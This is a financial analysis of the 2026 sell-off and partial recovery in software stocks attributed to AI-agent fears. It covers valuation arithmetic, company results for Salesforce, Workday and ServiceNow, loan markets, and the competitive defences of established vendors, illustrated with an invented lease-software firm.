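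The word "SaaSpocalypse" became popular that week. Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the share trading desk at the investment bank Jefferies, told Bloomberg, "We call it the 'SaaSpocalypse'". He usually gets credit for the word, though his "we" suggests that other traders were already using it. Singh and Ahmed of Reuters reported another nickname, "software-mageddon", which didn't catch on as well.

By 5 February, the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen for seven trading days in a row. It reached its lowest point in April, more than 26% below its late-January level, according to Jose (2026) in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*.

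### How much value disappeared?

The most widely repeated figure, $2 trillion, comes from JPMorgan. The bank's analysts wrote that software shares had fallen 34%, wiping out about $2 trillion "from the peak". Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*, quotes that sentence but also writes that the $2 trillion disappeared in a single week.

Other estimates suggest that $2 trillion is plausible for the whole fall from the peak to early February, but about twice too high for the worst week. Singh and Ahmed put the loss between 28 January and 5 February at about $1 trillion. Dow Jones' *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks* (2026) gives $1.6 trillion for about 140 companies from the start of the year to late February.

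The percentages also vary. The table includes an index that covers 153 business software companies, from 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026), a Chinese industry report, and another that covers 77 companies, from Activant Capital.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| S&P North American software index | January | −15% |
| State Street software fund, about 140 companies | Start of the year to late February | −20% |
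| The same fund | High in autumn 2025 to late February | Almost −30% |
| S&P 500 software and services index | Late January to the April low | More than −26% |
| 钛媒体's index | Early in the year to 10 April | −23.8% |
| Activant's index | November 2025 peak to May | More than −20% |

The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting date. On the same day, the State Street fund was down 20% since January and almost 30% from its high the previous autumn.

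The size of the fall also depends on how companies are weighted. 钛媒体 and State Street count every company equally, while the S&P 500 index gives large companies more weight. Suppose an index has two companies, one worth $90 billion that falls 10% and one worth $10 billion that falls 50%. The index falls 30% if the companies count equally, but only 14% if they are weighted by size. The three measures also cover different companies. The S&P 500 index, for example, includes Accenture, which is mainly a consultancy.

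### How a share can fall while sales grow

A simple formula for the value of a company whose cash flow grows at a steady rate is

**value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)**

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for holding the shares. A vendor that should produce $5 million of cash next year is worth $100 million (5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)) if investors demand 10% and expect growth of 5% a year. If they cut their growth forecast to 2%, it is worth $62.5 million (5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02)), or 37.5% less, even though they still expect it to grow every year.

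At 5% growth, the next five years of cash account for only 21% of the $100 million. Good results this year therefore do little to reassure an investor who is worried about the 2030s. Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs said in February that near-term earnings would often not be enough to disprove the long-term risk.

The formula also shows that a price reveals little about what investors expect. A 25% fall, roughly what the broad measures showed in April, would lower this vendor's price to $75 million. Investors might pay that because they expect the vendor to grow 3.3% a year instead of 5%, or because they see a 60% chance that nothing changes and a 40% chance that the vendor is worthless in ten years. In the first case they expect the software industry to grow more slowly, while in the second they think a large part of it could disappear.

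### Was it really AI?

The timing of the fall is the best evidence that AI caused it. Thomson Reuters shares had their worst day just after Anthropic released a tool for lawyers. The wider market was calm, whereas a general fear of recession would have hurt other shares too. *Software selloff giving you déjà vu?* (Pringle, 2026) reports that on 5 February the S&P 500 was only 2.6% below its record, while the software companies in the index were nearly 30% below their October peak.

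Interest rates are a weak alternative explanation. When government bonds pay more, investors demand a higher return from shares too, which raises the discount rate. But in the example above, the discount rate would have to rise from 10% to 13% to reduce the value as much as the cut in growth does. If rates were the main cause, bond yields should also have fallen as software shares recovered, but they rose. *Enterprise Software Stocks Rally as Tech Tape Slides* (Moadel, 2026) reports that yields on long-term US government bonds reached their highest level in nearly two decades on 23 September, when Salesforce and Atlassian rose about 3%. By then software shares had recovered most of their losses. Higher rates may have held share prices down, but something else must have driven both the fall and the recovery.

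Earlier overvaluation explains more. According to Dow Jones, companies in the State Street fund traded at more than 47 times their expected earnings at the peak in 2022 and about 19 times in late February 2026. Prices fell almost 30% during the sell-off. If profit forecasts barely changed in that time, the multiple was about 27 in the autumn (19 ÷ 0.7), and most of the drop from 47 happened before Claude Cowork was released.

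Activant's figures also suggest that software valuations were already low before the 2026 panic. The median company in its index had a forward revenue multiple of 3.6 in May, 60% below the long-term average, which implies an average of about 9. If the company's value had fallen 20% since the November peak, its multiple at the peak would have been 4.5, so the median vendor was probably already trading at around half the long-term average. Attributing the whole 60% gap to the panic would greatly exaggerate its effect.

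Fortune (2026) reported that Deutsche Bank took a similar view in February, calling the fall a readjustment of perhaps overly optimistic expectations. AI could still be a cause, because investors need some reason to become less optimistic, and Anthropic may have given them one.

Growth had also been slowing. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports that growth rates were 30% during the pandemic, fell steeply to a low in early 2025, then recovered slightly but soon levelled off. Software agents that could do office work were still new then. But AI may have contributed to the slowdown in another way, because IT departments were spending much of their extra money on it instead of on new software features.

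Struta also criticizes software companies for giving staff a lot of shares as pay. The total has more than doubled since 2019, and each new share leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the profit. Investors may tolerate this at a company growing 30% a year but object when its growth slows to 10%.

Some of the money moved elsewhere. In February much of it went to energy, materials and consumer staples, according to Pringle. *Goldman Sachs just ran some ugly numbers on the SaaSPocalypse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by late May hedge funds were selling software and buying chipmakers. An investor who sells Salesforce to buy a food company may just want less technology, but one who buys a chipmaker instead expects more spending on AI and may well think that Salesforce will suffer from it. Chip shares also did so well that software looked unattractive even to investors who thought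 software vendors were safe. By 6 October, the main chip index was up 87.5% for the year.

Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, added to the pressure. *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026) found that the proportion of North American software shares out on loan had been rising since September 2025, months before the worst selling. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson described how falling prices lead other people to sell. This can deepen a fall, so the size of the February losses is a poor measure of how much damage investors expected from AI.

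### Which companies fell most?

By July, some software companies had nearly doubled in value while others had lost a third or more. The figures below come from Pedone's *Software stocks have rarely seen such divergent performances* (2026).

| Company | Main product | Share price, start of 2026 to 6 July |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Security | +99.6% |
| Datadog | Monitoring of computer systems | +94.4% |
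| CrowdStrike | Security | +80.2% |
| Cloudflare | Internet infrastructure and security | +26.4% |
| Salesforce | Customer records | −34.4% |
| Workday | Staff and finance records | −34.5% |
| Adobe | Design and document tools | −34.7% |
| Atlassian | Project tracking | −45.4% |

The pattern fits the AI explanation fairly well. AI agents still need computers that are monitored and protected, and they may need more monitoring and protection than people do. The companies whose shares did worst sell programs that office workers use, often for a fee per seat. Over the year to July, infrastructure software gained 51% and application software lost 40%, according to an index from the investment bank Evercore ISI. Vertical software, the kind that Larch sells, lost 27%.

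It also fits an explanation based on growth. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) found that companies growing by more than 20% a year had gained in 2026 and slower ones had lost. Palantir was growing 47%, while Adobe and Salesforce were growing less than 10%. An investor could have avoided some of the worst losses in the table by selling every slow-growing vendor, without knowing anything about agents. The two explanations are hard to separate because the vendors most exposed to agents also tend to be older and slower-growing.

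Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks, had lost 42% by late February, the worst performance in the S&P 500. Households and small businesses buy much of what it sells, so fear that companies would cut software seats for office workers can't explain all of the loss. Investors may have worried that people would ask a chatbot to do their taxes.

The early selling was also a poor guide to which companies AI would help. CrowdStrike's shares fell along with Salesforce's in the first week of February, and Singh and Ahmed report that short selling increased most in security and SaaS companies. By October, the share prices of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had both more than doubled since January, because customers were spending heavily on security.

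ServiceNow's share price also swung widely. It was down 40% for the year in late April, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Which Software Stock Has Been the Worst Performer in 2026* (2026), but only 13% by mid-August, according to TheStreet Pro's *From Microsoft to Oracle, Charting Software Stocks Amid Resurgence*. The price rose about 45% in under four months, and it is very unlikely that the company's prospects for the 2030s changed that much.

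### Loans to software companies

Private equity firms bought many software companies from the late 2010s on, mostly with borrowed money. Software now makes up about 13% of the riskier corporate loans that banks arrange and sell to investors, according to Dow Jones, and a larger share of the loans that investment firms make directly.

Loan prices are useful because lenders need the borrower to repay them but don't benefit from fast growth. If investors only expected slower growth from a vendor, say 2% a year instead of 5%, its shares could lose over a third of their value while the price of its loans hardly changed. A sharp fall in a loan's price suggests that some investors fear the borrower won't repay it.

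Debt also makes a vendor much more fragile. Suppose a private equity firm buys Larch and leaves it with $15 million of debt at 10% interest. Larch makes an operating profit of $1.84 million a year, which covers the $1.5 million of interest. If customers then cut a tenth of their seats, profit could fall to $660,000, and Larch couldn't pay the interest. Without the debt, it would still be profitable.

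Ford and Reinicke report that more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies fell to distressed prices in the four weeks to 5 February. Shares in Blue Owl, Ares and KKR, three large investment firms that lend to software companies, each fell about 10% on 3 February. Blue Owl responded that software made up 8% of the assets it managed. Even if a quarter of that became worthless, the loss would be 2% of those assets.

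Some lenders had become cautious earlier. Bloomberg reports that Apollo cut the share of software in its direct lending funds by almost half during 2025, from about 20%. JPMorgan later restricted its lending to private credit funds after marking down the funds' loans to software companies, according to a Financial Times story cited in *Wall Street Is Optimistic That Worst Of Software Wipeout Is Over*. These are signs that lenders were worried about defaults, which is more serious than worry about growth. But a loan can trade at a distressed price while the borrower still pays its interest in full, and loan prices can also fall because a fund needs cash and has to sell.

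### The recovery

The iShares software fund, one of the most popular ways to invest in the sector, gained 41% between 13 April and 12 October, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026). That left it up 5.3% for the year, so it must have been down about a quarter in April. The S&P 500 software and services index had its best quarter since 2020 between July and September, and by 6 October it was also up 5% for the year.

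钛媒体's index recovered less. It had fallen 23.8%, so a full recovery required a 31% rise. By 10 November it had risen 25% from its low, which left it about 5% below its starting point. The index weights each company equally, so it better reflects the typical vendor, which probably did worse than funds that hold a lot of Microsoft and the big security companies.

Jose attributes the recovery largely to better profit forecasts, while Ehsan thinks investors were mostly paying more for similar profits. Ehsan seems closer to the truth. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast for the sector's profit growth in 2026 from 13.8% to 20.6%, which increases the expected profit by only about 6% (1.206 ÷ 1.138). Even after adding half a year of normal growth, profits would account for less than half of a 41% rise. The rest came from investors paying a higher multiple of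 profits, which means they became more confident about later years.

Software shares stopped falling even as coding agents improved, so prices weren't simply following what AI could do. Investors seem to have changed their minds about how soon customers would act. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, told Reuters that the SaaSpocalypse hadn't happened "anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street expected. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thinks the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centers may make AI coding a bigger threat.

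In early December, investors were still treating software companies very differently. *US SECTORS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that cybersecurity funds reached record highs after eight large technology companies backed American guidance on switching quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Investors expected customers to pay for the upgrade. The S&P 500's technology sector, which includes both software companies and chipmakers, fell 1.3% in the same week. By then, the index of chip shares was 21.5% below its average for the previous 200 trading days.

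## Have software companies' sales fallen?

Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow all had higher sales in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier. Investors sold all three companies' shares heavily in the first half of the year, so they are good companies to check for damage. But some of their growth came from buying other companies, and all three expect contracted revenue to grow more slowly next quarter. Some customers that have decided to cut seats will also still be paying for them because their contracts haven't ended.

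### The autumn results

Salesforce's revenue grew 13% (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*), and Workday's grew 11% (Ehsan, 2026, *Workday's AI Sales Tripled and Workday Stock Still Fell 7%*). ServiceNow's grew the most of the three, by 20.5%, according to a Chinese account of its results (金融界, 2026, *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会*).

Vendors also report contracted revenue (signed for but not yet earned), both in total and for the part due within 12 months. The table's Salesforce contract figures come from 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026), and ServiceNow's forecast comes from 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. The amounts due later are the totals minus the part due within 12 months. Workday's contract figures cover subscriptions only.

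| | Salesforce | Workday | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | 31 October | 31 October | 30 September |
| Revenue | $11.63 billion (+13%) | $2.71 billion (+11%) | $4.11 billion (+20.5%) |
| Contracted revenue due within 12 months | $33.6 billion (+14%) | $9.2 billion (+12%) | $13.65 billion (+20.5%) |
| Contracted revenue due later | $31.7 billion (+5%) | $18.3 billion (+3%) | $16.05 billion (+23%) |
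| Expected growth next quarter in revenue due within 12 months | 9% | 10–11% | 18.5% |

About a third of Salesforce's growth came from Informatica, a data management company it acquired in November 2025. Informatica contributed $470 million to the quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without it, revenue would have grown between 8% and 9%. Salesforce (2025) reported 9% growth for the same quarter a year earlier, so growth in the existing business has barely changed.

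Salesforce expects revenue growth to slow from 13% to between 8% and 10% next quarter. Most of this slowdown also comes from the Informatica purchase, which will add much less to the growth rate because Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the same quarter a year earlier. The middle of the forecast range was about 1% below what analysts expected, and Salesforce's shares fell more than 10%.

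ServiceNow has also been buying companies, including the security firm Armis, so some of its 20.5% growth probably came from acquisitions. Workday expects subscription growth to slow from 12.8% to 10% next quarter and to be about 11% in the year that starts in February 2027. At 11% a year, its sales would still double in under seven years.

Profits were weaker than sales, but lost customers had little to do with it. Salesforce's net income fell 2.5%, even though its operating margin rose from 21.3% to 22.8% and its operating profit rose by about a fifth. The fall came from items outside the ordinary business, such as interest, taxes or investments. ServiceNow's net income fell about 45%, and its operating margin fell from 17% to 9.5%. *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes the drop in margin to the cost of acquisitions.

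### How much of the growth is AI?

A vendor's total sales can rise while sales of its older products stagnate, if customers buy enough AI. Workday's AI products bring in more than $750 million a year, up more than 130%, while all its subscriptions bring in about $10.1 billion a year at the autumn rate. By a rough calculation, AI makes up 7% of Workday's subscription revenue and over a third of that revenue's growth. Subscription revenue grew 12.8% in total and about 8% excluding AI.

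The same calculation is much less certain for Salesforce. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) cites an earlier company figure of about $3.9 billion a year for Agentforce (its agent product) and Data 360 (which brings a customer's data together). A year ago the two brought in nearly $1.4 billion, according to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*, but Agentforce contributed just over $500 million of that, so most of what Salesforce presented as AI revenue came from a data product.

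Informatica also sells data products, and some of its revenue may now be in the $3.9 billion. If none of it is, Salesforce's earlier products, excluding Agentforce and Data 360, grew only about 2%. If all of it is, they grew about 7%. Salesforce has been raising prices, so 2% growth could easily mean that customers have fewer seats, but 7% would be harder to explain that way.

Sales of AI products can also replace a vendor's older sales instead of adding to them. Suppose a property manager pays Larch, the invented vendor of lease software, $50,000 for 50 seats. At renewal it drops 20 seats and buys a $20,000 agent from Larch instead. Larch can report $20,000 of new AI revenue, though the customer still pays $50,000 in total. CRN Asia reports that half of Salesforce's new sales of Agentforce and Data 360 a year ago came from existing customers. Some of those customers probably spent more in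 total, while others may have made a similar swap.

ServiceNow has raised its AI target for 2026 from $1 billion to $1.5 billion and then to $1.7 billion. Its chief executive, Bill McDermott, described the target as a level to reach by the end of the year, while 24/7 Wall St. described it as the yearly value of new contracts signed in 2026. These two measures could produce very different amounts. The three companies' AI figures are too inconsistent to use for ranking the companies.

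Figures for how much customers use AI have similar problems. Salesforce said its agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period, but it had restated the earlier number. Customers also may not pay separately for every task, and a vendor that gives an AI feature away can report heavy use without earning anything from it.

### Why cancellations take years to show

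Suppose a vendor earns $100 million a year from three-year contracts, with the same number expiring every month. All its customers decide today to cut a fifth of their seats at their next renewal. The vendor raises each existing customer's price per seat by 10% at that renewal and keeps it there. Each year it also signs new customers who together pay $6 million a year.

| Year | Existing customers, seat cuts only | Existing customers, with price rise | Total, with new customers | Net revenue retention |
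|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96.7m | $98m | $104m | 98% |
| 2 | $90.0m | $94m | $106m | 96% |
| 3 | $83.3m | $90m | $108m | 96% |
| 4 | $80.0m | $88m | $112m | 98% |

Seat cuts eventually cost this vendor $20 million a year, but only $3.3 million in the first year, because most contracts haven't expired yet. The price rise offsets 40% of the eventual loss. New customers keep total revenue growing every year, even though every existing customer cuts a fifth of its seats. Net revenue retention stays below 100% throughout, so a reader who saw that figure would know that existing customers were spending less.

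The autumn results came only about nine months after the panic began. If all customers with three-year contracts had decided in February to cut a fifth of their seats, about a fifth of those customers would have been able to do so at renewal by the middle of Salesforce's latest quarter. Revenue would have been about 4% lower than otherwise. Growth in Salesforce's existing business slowed by less than one percentage point, so immediate cuts on that scale look unlikely, unless price rises or AI sales offset them. The results are much weaker evidence about any cuts customers are planning for 2027 or 2028.

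Vendors can also make the delay longer by signing customers to longer contracts. Wheatley reports that Marc Benioff of Salesforce told analysts the company had extended contracts "across all segments". ServiceNow's customers are also signing for longer on average, according to its finance chief. Customers may do this because they trust the vendor or get a discount, but either way they can't leave as soon. A customer that signs for five years in 2026 will keep paying until 2031, even if it builds its own replacement in 2028.

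### Which figure would show damage first?

The best measure would be the number of seats customers keep when they renew, before any change in price. Vendors rarely publish it. Benioff called Salesforce's seats "durable" but, in Wheatley's account, didn't say how many there were.

Net revenue retention is the next best measure, though higher prices and AI add-ons can mask lost seats. ServiceNow instead highlights its 98% renewal rate, which measures how much business it keeps from customers who could have left. A customer that renews with 600 seats instead of 1,000 hasn't left, so the renewal rate can stay at 98% while revenue from existing customers falls.

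Contracted revenue reacts sooner than revenue, because a smaller renewal lowers it as soon as the customer signs. But the timing of renewals can distort it. Workday had expected its contracted revenue due within 12 months to grow 11% to 12%, and it grew 12.3% because some customers renewed early. Those customers won't renew again next quarter, when Workday expects growth of 10% to 11%. The early renewals therefore made the autumn figure look slightly too strong and might make the next one look too weak.

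The part due after the next 12 months is probably the earliest published sign that customers have doubts. Suppose a customer paying $1 million a year isn't sure it will still need the software in 2028, so it renews for one year instead of three. The vendor's revenue and the amount due within 12 months stay the same, but the amount due later is zero instead of $2 million.

The most worrying figure in the autumn results is the amount due later under existing contracts, which grew 23% at ServiceNow but only 5% at Salesforce and 3% at Workday. Slow growth seems to conflict with Benioff's statement about longer contracts, but they could both be true if many large customers are in the last year of their contracts. The amount due later would then be temporarily low and would recover when they renew. Workday's early renewals should have raised its figure, so 3% is weak even for a single quarter.

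Use of the software could fall before any of these, since companies often notice that staff have stopped opening a program well before the contract ends. Customer management software shows little sign of this so far. 钛媒体 (TMTPost), the Chinese technology site, cites a survey by the venture capital firm a16z in which 88% of respondents said they used such software at least as often as a year earlier. But people can open a program as often as before while their company plans to give fewer of them accounts. An agent that fills in customer records for the sales team might even make the program more useful to the people who still have access.

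### Looking for casualties

The three vendors in the table are large and still independent, so a survey of them would miss any company that AI had ruined. Suppose ten vendors each have revenue of $10 million, then two fail and the other eight grow 10%. A survey of the survivors would show 10% growth, even though the group's total revenue had fallen from $100 million to $88 million.

Private companies are especially hard to check because most publish no accounts. The strongest hint of trouble among them is still the fall in loan prices in February, but that shows only that lenders were worried.

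A struggling company might also disappear through a sale. According to Wheatley, Salesforce has completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, formerly Intercom. It has also agreed to buy Braze, which sells marketing software, for about $5.6 billion, and Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion. AI seems to have made Fin worth buying, so Fin is a poor example of a company that AI has hurt. Salesforce wanted Fin's customer service agent, which runs on a model that Fin developed itself, and described the technology as proven.

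Braze's sale is harder to judge, because its owners may have feared that AI would take its customers or may simply have received a good offer. Once the sale is complete, Salesforce will include Braze's revenue in its own, which will raise Salesforce's growth even if Braze's sales are shrinking. The same will happen with Cresta, so Salesforce's 2027 results will need the same correction as this year's.

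Layoffs at software companies are ambiguous evidence too. Workday announced in September that it would cut about 2.5% of its staff, or roughly 500 people, mostly in its product and technology team, according to *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat* (Riley, 2026). Riley doesn't give AI as the reason. If Workday made the cuts because coding agents let it develop the same products with fewer programmers, then AI helped the company.

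They could still hurt vendors in general. Gerrit Kazmaier, who runs Workday's product and technology, said, "I don't think we necessarily need more heads." Ehsan points out that Workday's customers could decide the same about their own staff, which would lower what they pay Workday.

The best-documented losses are of single customers, and are tiny compared with the vendors' sales. Salesforce expects revenue of about $46.3 billion this year. To lose 1% of that, it would have to lose about 770 contracts as large as the $600,000 one that Curative, a health insurer, cancelled. A small vendor with revenue of $12 million would lose 5% of its sales if it lost one such contract.

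### Did the results disprove the panic?

In a December review of 186 business software groups, 钛媒体 reported that software companies' sales had fallen, but argued that AI is expanding the market for software. The review's most original evidence is a March survey by the investment bank Jefferies, which asked heads of IT which existing spending they would most likely reduce substantially to pay for AI. The most common answer, given by 71%, was IT services companies, which set up and adapt software for customers. Only 12% named back-office software, such as accounting programs, and nobody named security.

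Vendors' own service revenue is a small test of this. Workday's non-subscription revenue, most of which comes from helping customers set up its software, fell about 8%, consistent with the survey. But ServiceNow's revenue from such services rose 10%. The Jefferies figure for back-office software is also more relevant to Workday than to Salesforce, whose main products are for sales and customer service staff.

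钛媒体 is right that the most extreme fear, that customers would abandon per-seat software, has not come true in 2026. If it had, Salesforce's existing business couldn't have grown at nearly the same rate as in 2025. The review is less convincing as a forecast, because many of the contracts behind this year's revenue were signed before agents could do much office work.

The review also has little evidence on whether AI is profitable for software companies. By November, 184 of the 186 groups had put AI into their products, but only 74 had published any figures on what it brought in, and 22 of those gave only numbers of users or customers. Four disclosed a profit or loss. 钛媒体 itself concludes that these disclosures aren't enough to judge profitability. Companies with good figures have more reason to publish them, so the vendors that published figures are probably earning more from AI than the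 average vendor.

钛媒体 reassures readers with a Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on business applications will grow 13.3% a year between 2024 and 2030, from $385 billion to $813 billion. Salesforce's existing business is growing between 8% and 9%, and Workday expects growth of about 11%. If Gartner is right and those rates continue, both companies will lose market share even as they report record sales, while ServiceNow would gain share.

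### Are mid-sized vendors in more danger?

In March 2025, almost a year before the share price panic, the consultancy AlixPartners predicted that mid-sized software companies would face an "unprecedented squeeze" between AI-native start-ups and the largest technology companies. Its *2026 Enterprise software technology predictions report* says that the disruption is arriving faster than the firm expected, and that many companies are "floundering".

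Growth at Salesforce doesn't contradict this forecast, because Salesforce isn't mid-sized. If anything, part of its growth could come from smaller vendors' customers.

The AI start-ups putting pressure on software companies are clearly getting stronger. TMTPost (钛媒体) reports that the yearly recurring revenue of Sierra, which sells customer service agents, rose from $200 million to more than $400 million between May and October. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, went from $492 million to $1 billion in four months, and Legora, which sells AI tools to lawyers, doubled to more than $200 million in half a year. Sierra's revenue is still less than 1% of Salesforce's. But a rival that adds $200 million in five months is a serious threat to a customer service vendor with sales of $300 million, if it is winning the same customers.

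Large companies, however, can afford to do things that mid-sized ones can't. Salesforce's three acquisitions total $11.9 billion. 钛媒体 also reports that Salesforce expects to pay Anthropic about $300 million for tokens this year, less than 1% of its revenue, and that it owns a stake in Anthropic. A mid-sized vendor would have less power to negotiate token prices and probably no stake in its supplier.

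These are reasons to expect a squeeze, but they don't show that one has happened. AlixPartners draws on its work with more than 300 software companies and is well known for helping businesses in trouble, so its clients may be in worse shape than the average vendor. It also sells advice on how to respond to the disruption it predicts. Net revenue retention at mid-sized vendors would be a better test, particularly at those whose products compete directly with an AI-native company's. If AlixPartners is right, retention should fall at those vendors well before it falls at Salesforce.

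## What protects established software companies, and how well?

Established vendors are hard to replace because moving a company's accounts or customer records is slow and risky. There is little evidence that AI agents have changed this for large customers. Vendors are less protected when competing for new spending, because another company's agent can do paid work using those records without replacing the vendor's software.

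### Ten advantages and a thousand cuts

On 9 February 2026, days after the worst of the selling, Torrijos and Hernandez (2026) called the "SaaS-pocalypse" a false prophecy in *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS*, a note for the data company PitchBook. "SaS" stands for "service as software", meaning that vendors sell finished work instead of tools. The note lists ten advantages vendors have and gives the challengers' reply to each.

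| Advantage | How it helps the vendor | The challengers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | It has salespeople, long contracts and a place on approved-supplier lists | Sell to one team at a time and show results within weeks |
| Data | Agents need the records it holds | Search many systems at once |
| Switching costs | Replacing core software is difficult and expensive | Add an agent and leave the old software in place |
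| Workflow | Staff already work on its screens | Coordinate work across several programs |
| Security and compliance | It has certificates and access controls | Get the same certificates fairly quickly |
| AI as an extra product | It can justify higher prices | Charge less, with no seat revenue to lose |
| Outcome-based pricing | It can earn part of what customers spend on wages | Price this way from the start |
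| Consolidation | Customers like to have fewer suppliers | Agents work across suppliers, so bundles matter less |
| Money | Its profits can pay for start-ups and computing power | Raise huge sums from investors |
| Business logic | Its software contains rules learned from thousands of customers | Learn the rules from expert users |

Two of the ten, charging for AI and charging by outcome, aren't really protection. They are ways to earn more from customers who stay, and start-ups can do both. Torrijos and Hernandez expect the market to split, with established vendors keeping the most important systems of record while challengers may win customer support and work that spans several programs.

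Activant Capital argued in May that software vendors face "death by a thousand cuts", though it agrees that no single danger justifies the fall in share prices. For example, if the start-up Console can resolve 50% to 70% of IT requests before anyone creates a ticket, ServiceNow's ticketing software becomes less valuable. Other start-ups automate the compliance paperwork that customers track in ServiceNow, or the work of the consultants who install it. ServiceNow could survive all of these competitors but still lose much of its growth.

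Activant also argues that defending against one danger can make another worse. A vendor that switches from per-seat to usage-based pricing may lose revenue at first, when investors are already worried. A vendor that buys a start-up with its own shares must hand over more of them if its share price has fallen.

Activant classified American and European start-ups that in 2025 raised more than $1 million in seed funding, usually a company's first large investment. It judged that only 27% competed directly with an established vendor but that 93% posed some kind of threat. Activant decided what counted as a threat, and many start-ups fail, so the 93% is better evidence of where founders see opportunities than of what vendors will lose.

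### Holding the data

A system of record protects its vendor because agents can't do much without the data in it. An agent that drafts a rent increase for a customer of Larch, the invented vendor of lease software, needs the current rent, the end date of the lease and the tenant's address, which are all stored in Larch's software.

The agent's supplier could help the customer copy the data elsewhere. This is easiest when each record makes sense by itself. A log entry showing that someone signed in at 9:14, for example, is just as useful in the new place. Activant's example is Splunk, which stores and searches computer logs. Some security teams now filter their logs, put most of them in cheap storage and use other companies' tools to search them for signs of an attack.

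Leases are harder to copy. The rent is a single number, but Larch also records earlier rents, who may approve a discount, and that a letter sent on 1 March started a 60-day notice period. If the copy loses the notice period, an agent might raise the rent too early. Activant accepts that this kind of context makes sales records in Salesforce much harder to move than Splunk's logs. It expects a vendor's risk to depend on how much its software does with the data besides storing it.

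The agent's supplier can also leave the data where it is. Glean, for example, sells an AI product that searches across Salesforce, Microsoft Teams and other programs. The established vendors keep the records and their subscription revenue, but Glean gets the new business.

The German company SAP shows how little holding customers' data can help a vendor sell them AI. Many large companies run their accounts, purchasing and supply chains on its software. In February, a survey by DSAG, a group for SAP's German-speaking customers, found that only 3% used SAP's AI in their daily operations, according to Huxiu's *企业AI智能体管理分裂* (2026). Of the companies that used AI, 77% used other suppliers' tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot. SAP objected to the size of the sample.

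SAP's own figures look much better. Torrijos and Hernandez cite the company's statement that more than two-thirds of its cloud orders in late 2025 included its AI platform. Both sets of figures could be true if customers received the AI as part of a larger purchase and hadn't started using it. Orders are weaker evidence than use, because customers who don't use a product have little reason to renew.

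### The cost of switching

Suppose one of Larch's customers pays $50,000 a year and a rival offers similar software for $35,000. To switch, the customer has to move its data, retrain its staff and run both systems side by side for a few months to check that the bills match. The costs below are invented.

| | Moving data | Retraining | Running both systems | Total | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
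| No agents | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | 4 years |
| Agents move the data | $2,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $42,000 | 2.8 years |
| Staff also work through an agent | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 | 1.6 years |

A coding agent can match the fields in two databases, write the program that converts them and test the result. But even if it cuts the cost of this work by 90%, the customer still needs almost three years to recover its money. The bigger change comes if staff no longer use Larch's screens, because they can ask their agent the same questions whichever program holds the leases and have little to relearn. The cost of checking is harder to reduce, because somebody has to take responsibility for the new bills being right.

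SAP provides the best evidence that large migrations are still hard. It will stop supporting its old system, ECC, at the end of 2027, and Huxiu reports that more than 10,000 customers still haven't moved off it. These customers are finding it hard to leave an old version even though they could stay with SAP. The deadline is also a risk for SAP, because a customer that has to pay for a migration anyway may find that moving to a competitor costs only a little more.

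Challengers often avoid the problem of high switching costs by working through the software a business already has. The start-ups Decagon and Sierra, for example, sell agents that answer customer service queries this way, while the existing software continues to store the data. High switching costs may even make these agents more attractive, because the alternative is to replace the whole system.

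### Links to other software

Larch exchanges data with its customers' banks, accounting programs and email. A rival has to rebuild those connections, and until recently each one was a separate programming job.

Agents weaken this defence by using shared standards. The most important is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives agents a common way to find and use the functions of other programs. Connecting each of 5 agents separately to each of 12 programs takes 60 links. With a common standard, each agent and program needs to support it only once, so 17 implementations are enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have already released connectors for Microsoft 365, Figma, Notion, Jira and Monday.com, according to Activant.

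Standards make connections cheaper for established vendors too, but connections are no longer an advantage if everyone has them. Vendors can still decide which connections they allow. In April, SAP changed its rules to support only connections that use its published interfaces. *SAP's API Clampdown Aims for Controlled AI Data Access* points out that many other companies' products depend on unpublished interfaces, and that rebuilding those products could be expensive or leave them with fewer features. The new rules might make customers more dependent on SAP, but they also penalize companies whose products make SAP more useful.

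### Compliance and legal liability

Large customers often ask for an independent security audit, known as a SOC 2 report, before they let a vendor hold their data. They also need controls on who can see the data and a record of who changed it. Established vendors already have all three.

AI may increase the value of good security. Activant cites an Anthropic test in which the model Claude Mythos exploited 72% of vulnerabilities in a version of Firefox, compared with less than 1% for the earlier Opus 4.5. Attackers with such a model could probably find holes quickly in a program a company built itself. But a vendor that holds data from thousands of companies is a more attractive target, so it needs much better security.

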